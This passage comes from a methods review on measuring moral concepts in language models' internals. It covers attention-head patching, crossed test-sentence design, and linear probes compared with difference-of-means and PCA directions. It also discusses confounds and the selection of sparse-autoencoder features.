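A measure of moral wrongness could also pick up violations of norms that aren't moral. In November 2026, Liga and colleagues carried out the most careful test of this possibility so far, on 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They examined whether the components that change a model's moral answers respond to moral content, to any judgment about what is better or worse, or to the word "morally".

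Their test items are pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one version better than the other:

| Standard | Shared part of the phrase | Better version | Worse version | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking | 80 |
| Prudence | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting | 37 |
| Etiquette | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding | 22 |
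| Aesthetics | … the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking | 24 |
| Evidence | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators who did not know the intended categories judged 242 pairs. For each pair, they chose the better version and rated from 0 to 3 how far the difference was a matter of each standard. Liga and colleagues kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators chose the intended version and at least four identified the intended class of standard (moral, non-moral or none). The mean moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms. For all 15 rejected pairs, too few annotators identified the intended class, usually because a second standard seemed just as relevant.

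Liga and colleagues gave each model every phrase with the ending "is morally" and with the ending "is". They measured the model's verdict as the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 negative ones. The model's preference for the better version in a pair is its verdict on that version minus its verdict on the other.

They then tested ten attention heads in each model, chosen earlier for their strong effect on answers to a different set of moral prompts. Using activation patching, they ran the model on the worse version of a phrase, copied in one head's output from the better version, and recorded how far the verdict moved. They divided this shift by the total over all heads to get that head's share of the effect. If the ten heads were specific to morality, their share would be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms.

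The heads did not carry a larger share of the effect for moral pairs than for pairs about other norms. With the word "morally", the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 (97.5 percent interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the share was slightly smaller for moral pairs. The heads were still important. With the word present, disabling them removed a median of 23 percent of the preference on moral pairs and 28 percent on pairs about other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, disabling them removed 37 to 39 percent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads.

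The heads may not be specific to norms. They carried about a fifth more of the effect for norms than for the descriptive pairs, but those pairs were all about things. Liga and colleagues therefore added phrases about good and bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share for luck as for norms. They seem to help a model evaluate what people do and what happens to them, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. When a model had to choose between two options labeled A and B, the ten heads mattered more on moral pairs than every random set in only 6 of the 14 models. Rating an act and choosing between acts may therefore depend on partly different mechanisms.

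The SAE features gave a different result. As the first section described, those that separated moral from neutral prompts mostly responded to the word "morally". When another word replaced "morally" at the end of a moral phrase, they were typically 79 percent as active for "ethically", 50 percent for "socially" and 31 percent for "logically". Putting "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence barely activated them. But when Liga and colleagues selected features that separated moral phrases from phrases about other norms with the same ending, most of the resulting sets did respond more strongly to moral content. In 11 of the 14 autoencoders, these features were only 9 to 40 percent as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones.

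The models do distinguish morality from manners and prudence. After five examples, they completed "is a matter of" with a word for the right standard 81 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. A linear classifier also identified the standard from the output of the ten heads, with a median accuracy of 83 percent. It did equally well on ten random heads, which suggests that this information is widespread.

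Topic does not fully explain these results. Liga and colleagues wrote "twins", which describe the same situation but differ in who bears the consequence, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs gave the moral twin the higher moral score in about 90 percent of cases. The information also has a small effect on verdicts. When Liga and colleagues removed the direction that carried it from the eight smaller models, moral preferences weakened by 2 to 11 percent. In seven of the eight, other preferences changed less or not at all.

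In the matrix, "moral" can name two different traits, the verdict (how good or bad an act is) and the category (how much morality is at issue). Comforting a crying child and mocking one have the same category but opposite verdicts. Perfect measures of the two traits would have a correlation of about zero on a test set with as many good acts as bad ones, but would be almost indistinguishable on a set with only wrongdoing and neutral acts.

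The same ambiguity affects each foundation. A probe trained to separate sentences about care from neutral ones measures whether care is at issue, while a model's rating of how cruel an act is measures a verdict. If the two disagree, the researcher may have defined two traits and called both "care". It is safer to use one definition for the whole matrix and include both good and bad acts, so that a measure of the other trait will be noticed.

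### Moral judgment and emotional tone

Emotional tone is harder to separate from morality than etiquette is, partly because some emotions are morally relevant. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* reports an experiment that changed a narrator's mood but not the act. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen-3-8B's average acceptability rating rose by 1.21 for positive emotions and fell by 1.15 for negative ones. GPT-5.1's average moved in the same directions, but by only 0.12 and 0.24.

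Four human raters judged 100 of the same situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Negative emotions lowered one rater's average by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85, but the raters did not generally condemn an act more because the narrator felt bad. This supports treating tone as a nuisance when a model's wrongness scores vary with it.

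But "Feeling remorse, I ..." doesn't only make a sentence sad. It also suggests that the narrator recognizes having done wrong, and remorse did raise the models' acceptability ratings. Joy about a cruel act could likewise suggest callousness. Sentences that test for tone should therefore get their mood from something that gives no information about the act or the person's attitude to it. For example, a man might return a lost wallet, or keep it, while a funeral or a wedding takes place across the street. A good measure of wrongness should differ between returning and keeping the wallet, but barely change between the funeral and the wedding. If tone is a trait in the matrix, a good measure of tone should do the reverse.

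### Building the test sentences

The most important rule is to cross the traits, so that knowing a sentence's level on one says nothing about its level on another. The following invented sentences cross harm with degradation, the negative side of sanctity:

| | No degradation | Degradation |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | The cook stirred parsley into the guest's soup. | The cook stirred saliva into the guest's soup. |
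| Harm | The cook stirred sedatives into the guest's soup. | The cook stirred sewage into the guest's soup. |

When the test set has equal numbers of sentences with harm only, degradation only, both, and neither, harm and degradation are uncorrelated in it. If measures of the two by different methods still correlate, the sentences' intended content can't explain it, so either the methods share a nuisance variable or the model links the two concepts. In ordinary text, the measures could also correlate because acts that involve degradation are often harmful.

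The saliva sentence also shows why people have to check that each sentence fits its cell. A believer in dyadic morality would expect raters to see harm in it. If they do, the sentence belongs in another cell. If no wording can fill the original cell, that is evidence for the harm-based view. Dungan and colleagues found that it matters whether an act affects the person who does it or someone else, so a test set that includes sanctity should also balance these two kinds of act. Otherwise, a supposed sanctity measure could be detecting acts that people do to themselves.

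Fully crossing the attributes soon requires a lot of sentences. Three traits and emotional tone, each at two levels, make 16 cells, or 320 sentences at 20 per cell. Five foundations and tone make 64 cells and 1,280 sentences. Since the matrix uses only pairwise correlations, it is enough to balance every pair of attributes, and eight well-chosen combinations can do this for up to seven two-level attributes. But most of those combinations would put three or four attributes into one sentence, which would often make the sentence contrived, so using fewer traits is probably better.

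The test sentences should also match in form, because even small average differences can make two concepts easy to tell apart. The vignettes behind the directions in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* are all single sentences of similar length, but those about loyalty average 14.7 words and those about ordinary social norms average 11.9. Given the reported spreads, and assuming roughly normal distributions, choosing the longer sentence from a pair with one of each would identify the loyalty sentence about 88 percent of the time. A simple sentiment score would tell loyalty from authority in about 84 percent of pairs. The researchers tested their directions on Reddit posts, which reduces the risk that length explains their results. But if a matrix scored the vignettes themselves, all the methods could pick up length and sentiment.

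Liga and colleagues found that in about a third of their 73 original moral pairs, the two versions had different numbers of tokens, so copying a head's output from one version to the other put some of it at the wrong position. This misalignment created an apparent difference between two types of processing that depended entirely on which version was longer. In their new pairs, both versions have the same number of tokens for every model.

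The text around each item should also stay the same. The first control phrases ended in words such as "is typically", while the moral ones ended in "is morally". In one model, the average head had 2.25 times as much effect on the moral phrases as on the controls, which could have been mistaken for widespread moral specialization. When the researchers instead compared the moral phrases with phrases about other norms with the same ending and answer words, the ratio fell to 1.03.

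Even a fixed ending can suit some items better than others. With "is morally", the models' median preference for the better version was 1.00 for moral pairs, 0.69 for other norms and 0.37 for descriptive pairs. With "is" alone, the figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.64. Researchers should therefore compute the matrix with at least two endings, including one with no moral word. They should also record hidden states before the model reads any rating question, since a question such as "How unfair is this?" names the trait.

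Finally, the sentences in the matrix should not be used to build the measures, whether for training a probe, choosing a layer or picking SAE features, because each of these steps fits chance patterns in the sentences it uses. In one of Liga and colleagues' early analyses, a ratio meant to measure the selected features' specificity was 17.85. It was 1.92 in an analysis that accounted for the selection. Closely related sentences, such as the four about soup, should all go in the same data split. Otherwise, a probe could be trained on one and tested on a near copy.

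A further check is to choose heads on pairs about other norms as well, because heads chosen on moral pairs will tend to favor moral pairs a little even if they have nothing to do with morality. Liga and colleagues did this. With two example sentences before the phrase and "is morally" after it, heads chosen on moral pairs favored new moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, and heads chosen on other norms favored new pairs about those norms by a factor of 1.01. Without the 1.01 for comparison, 1.04 might have looked like a small moral preference.

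Language models can help write the items, as they did for Liga and colleagues, but people should make the final decisions. Three recent models agreed closely with the annotators on clear cases, but together they would have kept 14 of the 15 pairs that the annotators rejected. Those pairs mixed two standards, which is the kind of pair a crossed design most needs to exclude. If language models judged the items, one of the methods being tested would also help choose the test sentences, which could make the models' moral ratings look more valid than they are.

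## Linear probes and contrastive reading vectors

Linear probes and reading vectors are the two most common methods for scoring the test sentences. Both use a separate set of labeled texts to produce a direction, and they differ only in the final calculation. The choice of calculation can change the direction considerably, even when the texts, labels and model stay the same.

### From labeled texts to a direction

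To build a direction for care, a researcher would:

1. Collect texts and label each one 1 if it involves care and 0 if it doesn't. Many researchers write them in pairs that differ in little else, such as "The nurse mocked the patient" and "The nurse weighed the patient".
2. Run the model on each text and store its hidden state after one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
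3. Compute a direction from the stored hidden states.
4. Score new texts by projecting their hidden states onto the direction.

There are three common ways to do step 3. **Logistic regression** gives a linear probe. It estimates the probability that a text has label 1 as 1/(1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)), where *b* is a constant, and adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The direction is *w*, scaled to length one.

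The **difference of means** needs no training. Its direction is Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average hidden state of texts labeled 1 and μ₀ is the average hidden state of the others.

**Paired principal component analysis** (PCA) subtracts the neutral text's hidden state from the other text's in each pair, then finds the line along which these differences vary most. The line has no inherent direction, so the researcher also has to choose a sign. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering models, reverses the direction if the positive texts score lower on average than the negative ones.

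PCA usually begins by subtracting the mean, which can remove the concept direction when the data are differences between paired hidden states. Suppose three pairs have the differences (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1). Every pair differs by two units along the first axis, and the difference of means is (2, 0). Subtracting that mean leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), whose first principal component is (0, 1), perpendicular to the concept direction. Without the subtraction, the first component is (1, 0). One of the two variants in *EasySteer* avoids the problem by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both of its hidden states. The resulting vectors already average zero, so subtracting their mean changes nothing.

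The choice of layer in step 2 matters too, because a "care direction" is specific to the layer at which it is computed. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed differences of means for 17 concepts in 29 models and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of a stretch of layers in which the concept became easy to separate. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have left it at about 0.97.

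Whether the last token or an average over tokens works better can depend on the dataset. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, used such directions to pick the correct program out of four. On one benchmark, averaging over the program's tokens gave 71 to 77 percent accuracy, while the last token gave 48 to 54 percent. On another, the last token gave 65 to 75 percent and averaging gave 50 to 64 percent. Researchers building a matrix should use the same layer and token for every trait. Otherwise, two traits could look distinct only because their scores come from different places in the model.

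### Why a good probe and the mean difference point different ways

A score separates two groups well when the gap between their averages is large compared with the spread within each group. For a direction *w*, the gap is *w*·Δμ. The variance within a group is *w*ᵀΣ*w*, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the hidden state varies, and how much each pair varies together, among texts with the same label. The best direction maximizes

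(*w*·Δμ)² / (*w*ᵀΣ*w*)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σ*w* must be proportional to Δμ, so

*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

This direction is Fisher's linear discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data. The difference of means ignores the covariance, so in general it matches the best classifier only if the hidden states spread equally in all directions.

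Take a hidden state with just two numbers. Suppose that wrong acts score one unit higher than other acts on the first number, on average, and no higher on the second, so Δμ = (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. Then

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

The best classifier is proportional to (1, −0.9), and its cosine with Δμ is 1/√(1 + 0.81) = 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees.

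The second number helps the classifier even though its average is the same for wrong acts and other acts. Suppose that both numbers rise when a text is upsetting, and only the first also rises when the act is wrong. The classifier can then use the second number to estimate how much of the first is due to upset, and subtract that amount. This cuts the variance within each group from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the gap between the group averages at 1. With normal distributions, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.95.

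The weight of −0.9 therefore doesn't mean that wrong acts lower the second number. Sadeghi and Becker distinguish between a filter, the set of weights that best detects a concept, and a pattern, the way the hidden state shifts when the concept is present. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix gives the pattern, Σ(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points in the same direction as Δμ.

The same arithmetic affects comparisons between traits. If a second concept, unfairness, raises only the second number, its mean difference is (0, 1). The two mean differences are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, but the two best classifiers are (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), with a cosine of −0.99. The concepts therefore look unrelated when compared by mean differences and like opposites when compared by classifiers, although the hidden states are identical. A cosine between two trait directions is hard to interpret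 without knowing which calculation produced it.

A hidden state with 2,048 numbers has about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances. That is far too many to estimate from a few hundred texts, and the estimated Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a constant λ to every variance and use (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ, where *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects heavily for the spread within groups, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. In the example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.45), whose cosine with Δμ is 0.91.

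They tested this range of directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, on true and false answers and on positive and negative reviews. Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance within groups. There the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Toward the probe end of the range, the cosine with the difference of means was only 0.25 to 0.46, so real directions can differ more than those in the example. (For steering, directions nearer the difference of means worked better.)

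The two calculations sometimes perform similarly. Henry compared them on the 17 concepts in six models. On new texts, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.965 for the difference of means. The difference of means reached 0.99 in 54 of the 102 combinations of concept and model. In the 22 where it fell below 0.95, logistic regression's AUROC was 0.119 higher on average. These cases were concentrated in deception, threat severity, causation and authorization. Deception and authorization are close to traits that a moral matrix might include.

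Methods that detect a concept better can produce less stable directions. The difference of means uses only the two group averages, while *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression fits its direction to all the training texts. Correcting for spread also puts heavy weight on parts of the hidden state that vary little, where small errors in the estimates matter most. For one model reading English, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports an average agreement of 0.858 between differences of means from two halves of the same texts, but 0.516 between probe weights. The layer used favored the difference of means, which may exaggerate the gap.

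### Mean differences and paired principal components

For matched pairs, the average of the differences is exactly the difference of means. The first principal component, if the mean stays in, is the leading eigenvector of

ΔμΔμᵀ + *C*

where *C* is the covariance of the differences from pair to pair. Henry uses this formula to explain when the two directions agree. If the concept shifts every pair by a similar and large amount, the ΔμΔμᵀ term dominates and the component is almost the same as Δμ. If the pairs vary more in something else, the component follows that instead.

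Suppose the concept separates the two sentences in each pair by two units along the first axis, and differences in sentence length add variance *v* along the second. The component points along the concept if *v* is below 4 and along sentence length if *v* is above 4. The difference of means is (2, 0) in both cases, because the length differences average to zero.

Length differences between paired sentences cancel only if neither side of the pairs is longer on average. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, the difference of means keeps everything that differs systematically between the two groups, so if the moral sentences are usually longer, length becomes part of the direction. PCA can miss a concept entirely when something else varies more, while the difference of means mixes the concept with whatever accompanies it.

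In Henry's data, the principal component and the difference of means were nearly equivalent. The principal component's AUROC was lower by 0.007 at one layer and 0.005 at another, and the median cosine between the two directions was about 0.99. But in the 26 of 204 comparisons where the cosine was below 0.90, the principal component's AUROC was lower by 0.139 on average. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that the difference of means did better on both of their benchmarks. Of the choices they compared, this was the only one where the better option never changed.

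Paired PCA seems to work poorly on moral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson applied it to the six moral foundations, the first component explained only 8 to 11 percent of the variance, classified sentences poorly and had cosines of 0.07 to 0.26 with the probe directions. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to having only about 32 pairs per foundation, but the gap in Henry's data was about the same with 10 pairs as with 200, so sample size is probably not the whole explanation. Sentences about betrayal can involve marriages, armies or business partners, and this variety could outweigh the shift they share. Subtracting the mean first would also produce such a result. In either case, a low cosine between the component and the difference of means suggests the component may be measuring something else.

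### Overlap among six moral probes

Reblitz-Richardson's probes show how much moral traits overlap within one method, although in cosines between directions and not in correlations between scores. Each moral sentence had its own neutral twin of similar length, structure and topic, and the probes read hidden states averaged over all tokens. At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, the cosines were:

| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority |
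|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.26 | | | | |
| Liberty | 0.22 | 0.24 | | | |
| Loyalty | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 | | |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 | |
| Sanctity | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The average similarity is 0.26. If each direction is the sum of a part shared by all six and a part of its own, the shared part makes up about a quarter of its squared length. The similarities don't follow the division into individualizing and binding foundations, since liberty is about as close to loyalty and authority as those two are to each other. But a formal test of the grouping had almost no power, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the lowest possible *p*-value was 0.10.

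Each probe had only 64 training sentences and 16 test sentences. Nearly every probe classified all its test sentences correctly at some layer, but a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79 percent. When Reblitz-Richardson refitted the probes on resampled pairs, the new directions had average cosines with the originals of 0.74 to 0.83 in the first six layers and mostly above 0.80 in the later ones. Directions fitted to new sentences would agree less with the originals, because a resample contains about 63 percent of the original pairs. Noise in the directions also pulls the cosines between foundations toward zero, so the true overlap may be somewhat higher than 0.26.

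The choice of neutral sentences can change the overlap between probes more than the choice of concepts does. The non-moral probes for sentiment, register (formal or informal style), grammaticality, tense, number and topic had an average cosine of only 0.013 when each had its own neutral twins. When six non-moral probes shared one set of 40 neutral sentences, the average was 0.53, twice the figure for the moral foundations.

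A rough calculation shows how subtracting the same neutral average from two unrelated concepts can make them look similar. Let *a* and *b* be the average hidden states for the two concepts and *n* the average for the shared neutral set, and suppose the three vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The differences of means are *a* − *n* and *b* − *n*. Their dot product is *n*·*n* and each has a squared length of 2(*n*·*n*), so their cosine is 0.5, while the cosine between *a* and *b* is 0. In a matrix, this would raise same-method overlap for every pair of traits.

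The overlap also depends on the estimator. At layer 0, the average cosine between foundations was 0.22 for probe weights and 0.41 for differences of means from the same sentences, and neither figure is the true similarity of the concepts. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the difference of means retains more of what moral sentences have in common, while the probe mainly captures what best separates each foundation from its neutral twins.

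The non-moral probes can't show whether the moral overlap comes from a shared emotional charge. Only one of the six, the sentiment probe, involved emotion, and in the average it is compared only with concepts such as tense and number. A fairer comparison would use six emotional but non-moral subjects, such as illness, storms and lost pets, each with its own matched calm examples. If those directions also had an average cosine near 0.26, emotional charge could account for all the overlap between the foundations. Reblitz-Richardson proposed a control of this kind, with positive and negative emotion, but did not run it.

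### How a nuisance enters through the training texts

The influence of emotional tone on a direction depends partly on how often it accompanies the trait in the training texts. Suppose that a wrong act shifts the hidden state by a vector *u* and a distressing description shifts it by *v*. If 90 percent of the wrong acts and 10 percent of the others have distressing descriptions, then

Δμ = *u* + (0.9 − 0.1)*v* = *u* + 0.8*v*

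and most of the distress shift becomes part of the "wrongness" direction. If half of each group is distressing, *v* drops out. A trained classifier has the same incentive to use distress in the unbalanced texts, because there distress really does help to predict the label.

Klein tested four combinations of trait and nuisance, none of them moral, including the restaurant reviews in the first section. For each combination and model, he computed 70 directions at seven layers, using differences of means, logistic regression and partial least squares. In the most unbalanced training sets, trait and nuisance matched in 90 percent of texts. He then edited only the nuisance in new texts and measured how far the score moved, as a fraction of the gap between the two classes. The table gives the range among directions whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best one's.

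| Trait | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative review | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, changing a person's gender could move one occupation score nearly five times as far as another, equally accurate score. Accuracy did not reliably predict which directions were more sensitive, and the relation between accuracy and sensitivity was positive in some combinations and negative in others.

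The first-person results suggest that probes pick up unrelated attributes because of the training texts. In ordinary reviews, writers refer to themselves about equally often in positive and negative reviews (68 and 66 percent), while negation is much more common in negative ones. Yet when Klein made first-person wording and negation each match the trait 90 percent of the time, the probes picked up first-person wording at least as much as negation. A moral probe could therefore pick up an attribute unrelated to morality if it happened to appear mostly on one side of the training sentences.

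When trait and nuisance were independent in training, the average shift among the most accurate directions was between −0.08 and 0.08 for three of the four combinations. For the fourth, restaurants in Qwen2.5-7B, it was still as high as 0.28. The shifts for service and food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so a direction that follows service also responds to food. In the formula above, balancing the texts removes *v* from Δμ, but if *u* and *v* point in similar directions, a score along *u* still changes when only *v* is present. Harm and distress may well have similar directions too.

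Checking that a score responds to its trait doesn't help find the better directions. On the restaurant reviews, the scores from every direction with near-best accuracy moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap between classes when Klein edited the service comments, while the effect of editing the food comments ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the directions all showed evidence of convergent validity but differed greatly in discriminant validity.

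Klein found an easy way to choose between them by comparing their accuracy only on texts where the trait and the nuisance disagree. For the occupation scores in Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the average effect of gender from 0.22 to 0.13 with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Removing the gender direction from the hidden states before training lowered it to 0.03. The restaurant scores improved proportionally less, from 0.69 to 0.54 with the first method and 0.34 with the second. For moral wrongness, suitable texts would describe thefts in mild words and harmless acts in upsetting circumstances. Both methods need labels for the nuisance, so they can only deal with nuisances that the researcher has thought of.

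### Whether probes and reading vectors are separate methods

A linear probe and a difference-of-means vector computed from the same texts are likely to pick up the same confounds. If the morally wrong acts in those texts are more distressing on average than the other acts, both directions will tend to reflect distress, and their scores will agree partly for that reason. On Campbell and Fiske's scale, this agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

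Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest that the choice of texts affects a direction more than the method of calculating it. Probe and mean-difference directions for the same foundation, calculated from the same sentences, had average cosines of 0.67 to 0.72. A separate test on OLMo-2 7B compared mean-difference directions from the original sentences with those from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios that psychologists wrote and checked with human raters. For the same foundation, the cosines were only 0.07 to 0.21, with an average of 0.16.

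Treating the two sets of texts as two methods gives a rough version of the strict criterion. Directions for the same foundation have an average agreement of 0.16 across the two sets. The average overlap between different foundations at one middle layer is 0.41 within the original sentences and 0.62 within the vignettes. The directions fail the criterion by a wide margin, but this comparison is too harsh because using only five vignettes per foundation makes those directions noisy and lowers the agreement, while using one neutral set for all six foundations raises the overlap.

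Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive cosines as evidence that the directions are not artifacts of one dataset. Some agreement is real, since random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. But the agreement could come from something that all moral sentences share, such as emotional charge. To rule this out, the care direction from one dataset would have to be closer to the other dataset's care direction than to its fairness or loyalty directions, which is Campbell and Fiske's second criterion.

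Low agreement between a probe and a reading vector is also hard to interpret. In the two-number example, scores from the best classifier and the difference of means correlate at only 0.59 on a test set with equal numbers of wrong and other acts, even though both directions come from the same concept and have no estimation error. A researcher seeing this might wrongly conclude that the model has two kinds of wrongness.

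To separate the influence of the training texts from that of the calculation, researchers can have different people write two sets of texts and compute both a probe and a difference of means from each set, giving four scores for every trait. If scores from the same texts agree much more than scores from the same calculation, the texts are the more important part of the method. A probe and a reading vector included in the same matrix should therefore at least be built from separately written texts with separate neutral sentences. Even then, both are linear readings of the same hidden states, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a different kind of method.

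## Sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders also use hidden states, but learn their directions from ordinary text without moral labels. If such a direction agreed with a probe trained on moral labels, that would be stronger evidence than agreement between a probe and a reading vector built from the same sentences. However, researchers must choose which of many thousands of features represents care, and the usual ways of choosing also rely on moral labels.

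### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in one hidden state *h*, turns it into a long list of activations *a*, and rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from that list:

*a* = σ(*Wh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*

Each of the *m* features has an activation *a*ᵢ, which measures how strongly it is present at that token, and a decoder direction *d*ᵢ, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active. Researchers call the set of decoder directions a dictionary. The function σ sets most activations to zero. For example, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2 and kept only the 64 largest activations at each token. Other designs remove activations below a learned threshold or penalize the sum of all activations.

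With a penalty, training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to minimize

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₘ)

Suppose the hidden state is (1.3, 1.5) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 1.3 on (1, 0) and 1.5 on (0, 1) reconstruct the state exactly, with a loss of 2.8α. A single activation of 2 on (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.2, 1.6), with a loss of 0.02 + 2α. The single feature has the lower loss whenever α is above 0.025, but it leaves a reconstruction error of (0.1, −0.1).

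This remainder is the reconstruction error, and it can be large. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured it on simple English sentences. SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, reproduced 93.6 percent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's hidden states. SAEs trained for the paper, which keep only the largest activations, reproduced 73 to 78 percent. A moral concept could account for less than 1 percent of the variance, so an SAE could omit it with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Failing to find a care feature therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of care.

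SAEs are arguably an independent method because the dictionary is trained before the researcher writes any labeled moral sentences. An imbalance in those sentences would distort a difference of means, but it cannot change a decoder direction that is already fixed. SAEs can still learn the association between wrongdoing and distress from ordinary text, so agreement between an SAE feature and a probe would be strongest as evidence if the probe's training sentences had separated wrongness from distress.

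Some recent SAEs use labels in training, so their features are not independent of those labels. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on differences between the hidden states of positive and negative texts, so the labels shaped its dictionary. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), SAEs trained partly to match known concepts represented those concepts better than SAEs trained without labels. This result supports using labels when the aim is accuracy, but using them makes the features less useful as a check on a probe.

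### How choosing features brings the labels back

One way to find a care feature is to take an existing care direction, such as a probe's, and choose the feature whose decoder direction has the highest cosine with it. The cosine needs to be well above chance, because in 2,048 dimensions the best of 16,384 random directions would reach about 0.09. Even a feature with a high cosine isn't independent evidence, because the researcher chose it for its similarity to the existing direction.

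Any nuisance signal in the probe can affect which feature is chosen. If all the probes respond to distress, the chosen features probably will too, which raises both the baseline and same-trait agreement. Campbell and Fiske's second criterion allows for that shared effect, but not for something that only the care probe picked up, such as hospital scenes in its training texts. If the chosen feature also responds to hospitals, only same-trait agreement rises. Suppose care accounts for .35 of the variance in both scores and hospitals for another .25. Same-trait agreement would be .60, as in the passing matrix, but care would contribute little more than half of it.

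Researchers can instead choose the feature whose activation best predicts the labels in a corpus, which amounts to a probe limited to one feature. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that applies difference of means to features, ranking them by the gap between their average activations on positive and negative texts. Both rules also inherit the corpus's weaknesses, as with the features that separated moral from neutral prompts by responding to the word "morally".

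Searching a large dictionary of features also produces chance matches. With 64 labeled sentences and 16,384 unrelated features whose activations were normally distributed, the best correlation with the labels would be nearly 0.5 by chance. Testing the feature on new sentences can expose a chance match, but not a match caused by a nuisance that the new sentences share with the old ones.

A probe trained on feature activations depends even more directly on the linear-probe method. Let *w*ᵢ be row *i* of *W* and *v*ᵢ the probe's weight on feature *i*. Among texts that activate the same features,

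score = Σ*v*ᵢ*a*ᵢ = (Σ*v*ᵢ*w*ᵢ) · *h* + constant

which is an ordinary linear probe on the hidden state. The two differ only because different texts activate different features. If researchers train both on the same labeled sentences, their agreement is close to reliability.

Researchers can choose features by their generated descriptions, without a labeled corpus. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common, and the researcher searches the descriptions for the concept of care. The choice of feature then depends on the describing model's idea of care. This may inflate agreement with behavioral judgments, especially if the same model or a closely related one produces both the descriptions and the judgments. If researchers describe a feature by its effect on the model's output, as Hiramatsu and colleagues did, the choice also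 depends on steering.

| Selection rule | Method it depends on | Entries it is most likely to inflate |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a direction | The probe or reading vector that supplied the direction | Same-trait agreement with that method; the baseline too, if its directions share a nuisance |
| Correlation with labels | Probes and reading vectors from the same corpus | Same-trait agreement with both; same-method overlap among features, if all traits' texts share a tone or neutral set |
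| Probe on activations | Linear probe | The same entries, with the largest effect on agreement with the linear probe |
| Generated description | Behavioral judgment | Same-trait agreement with the model's ratings |

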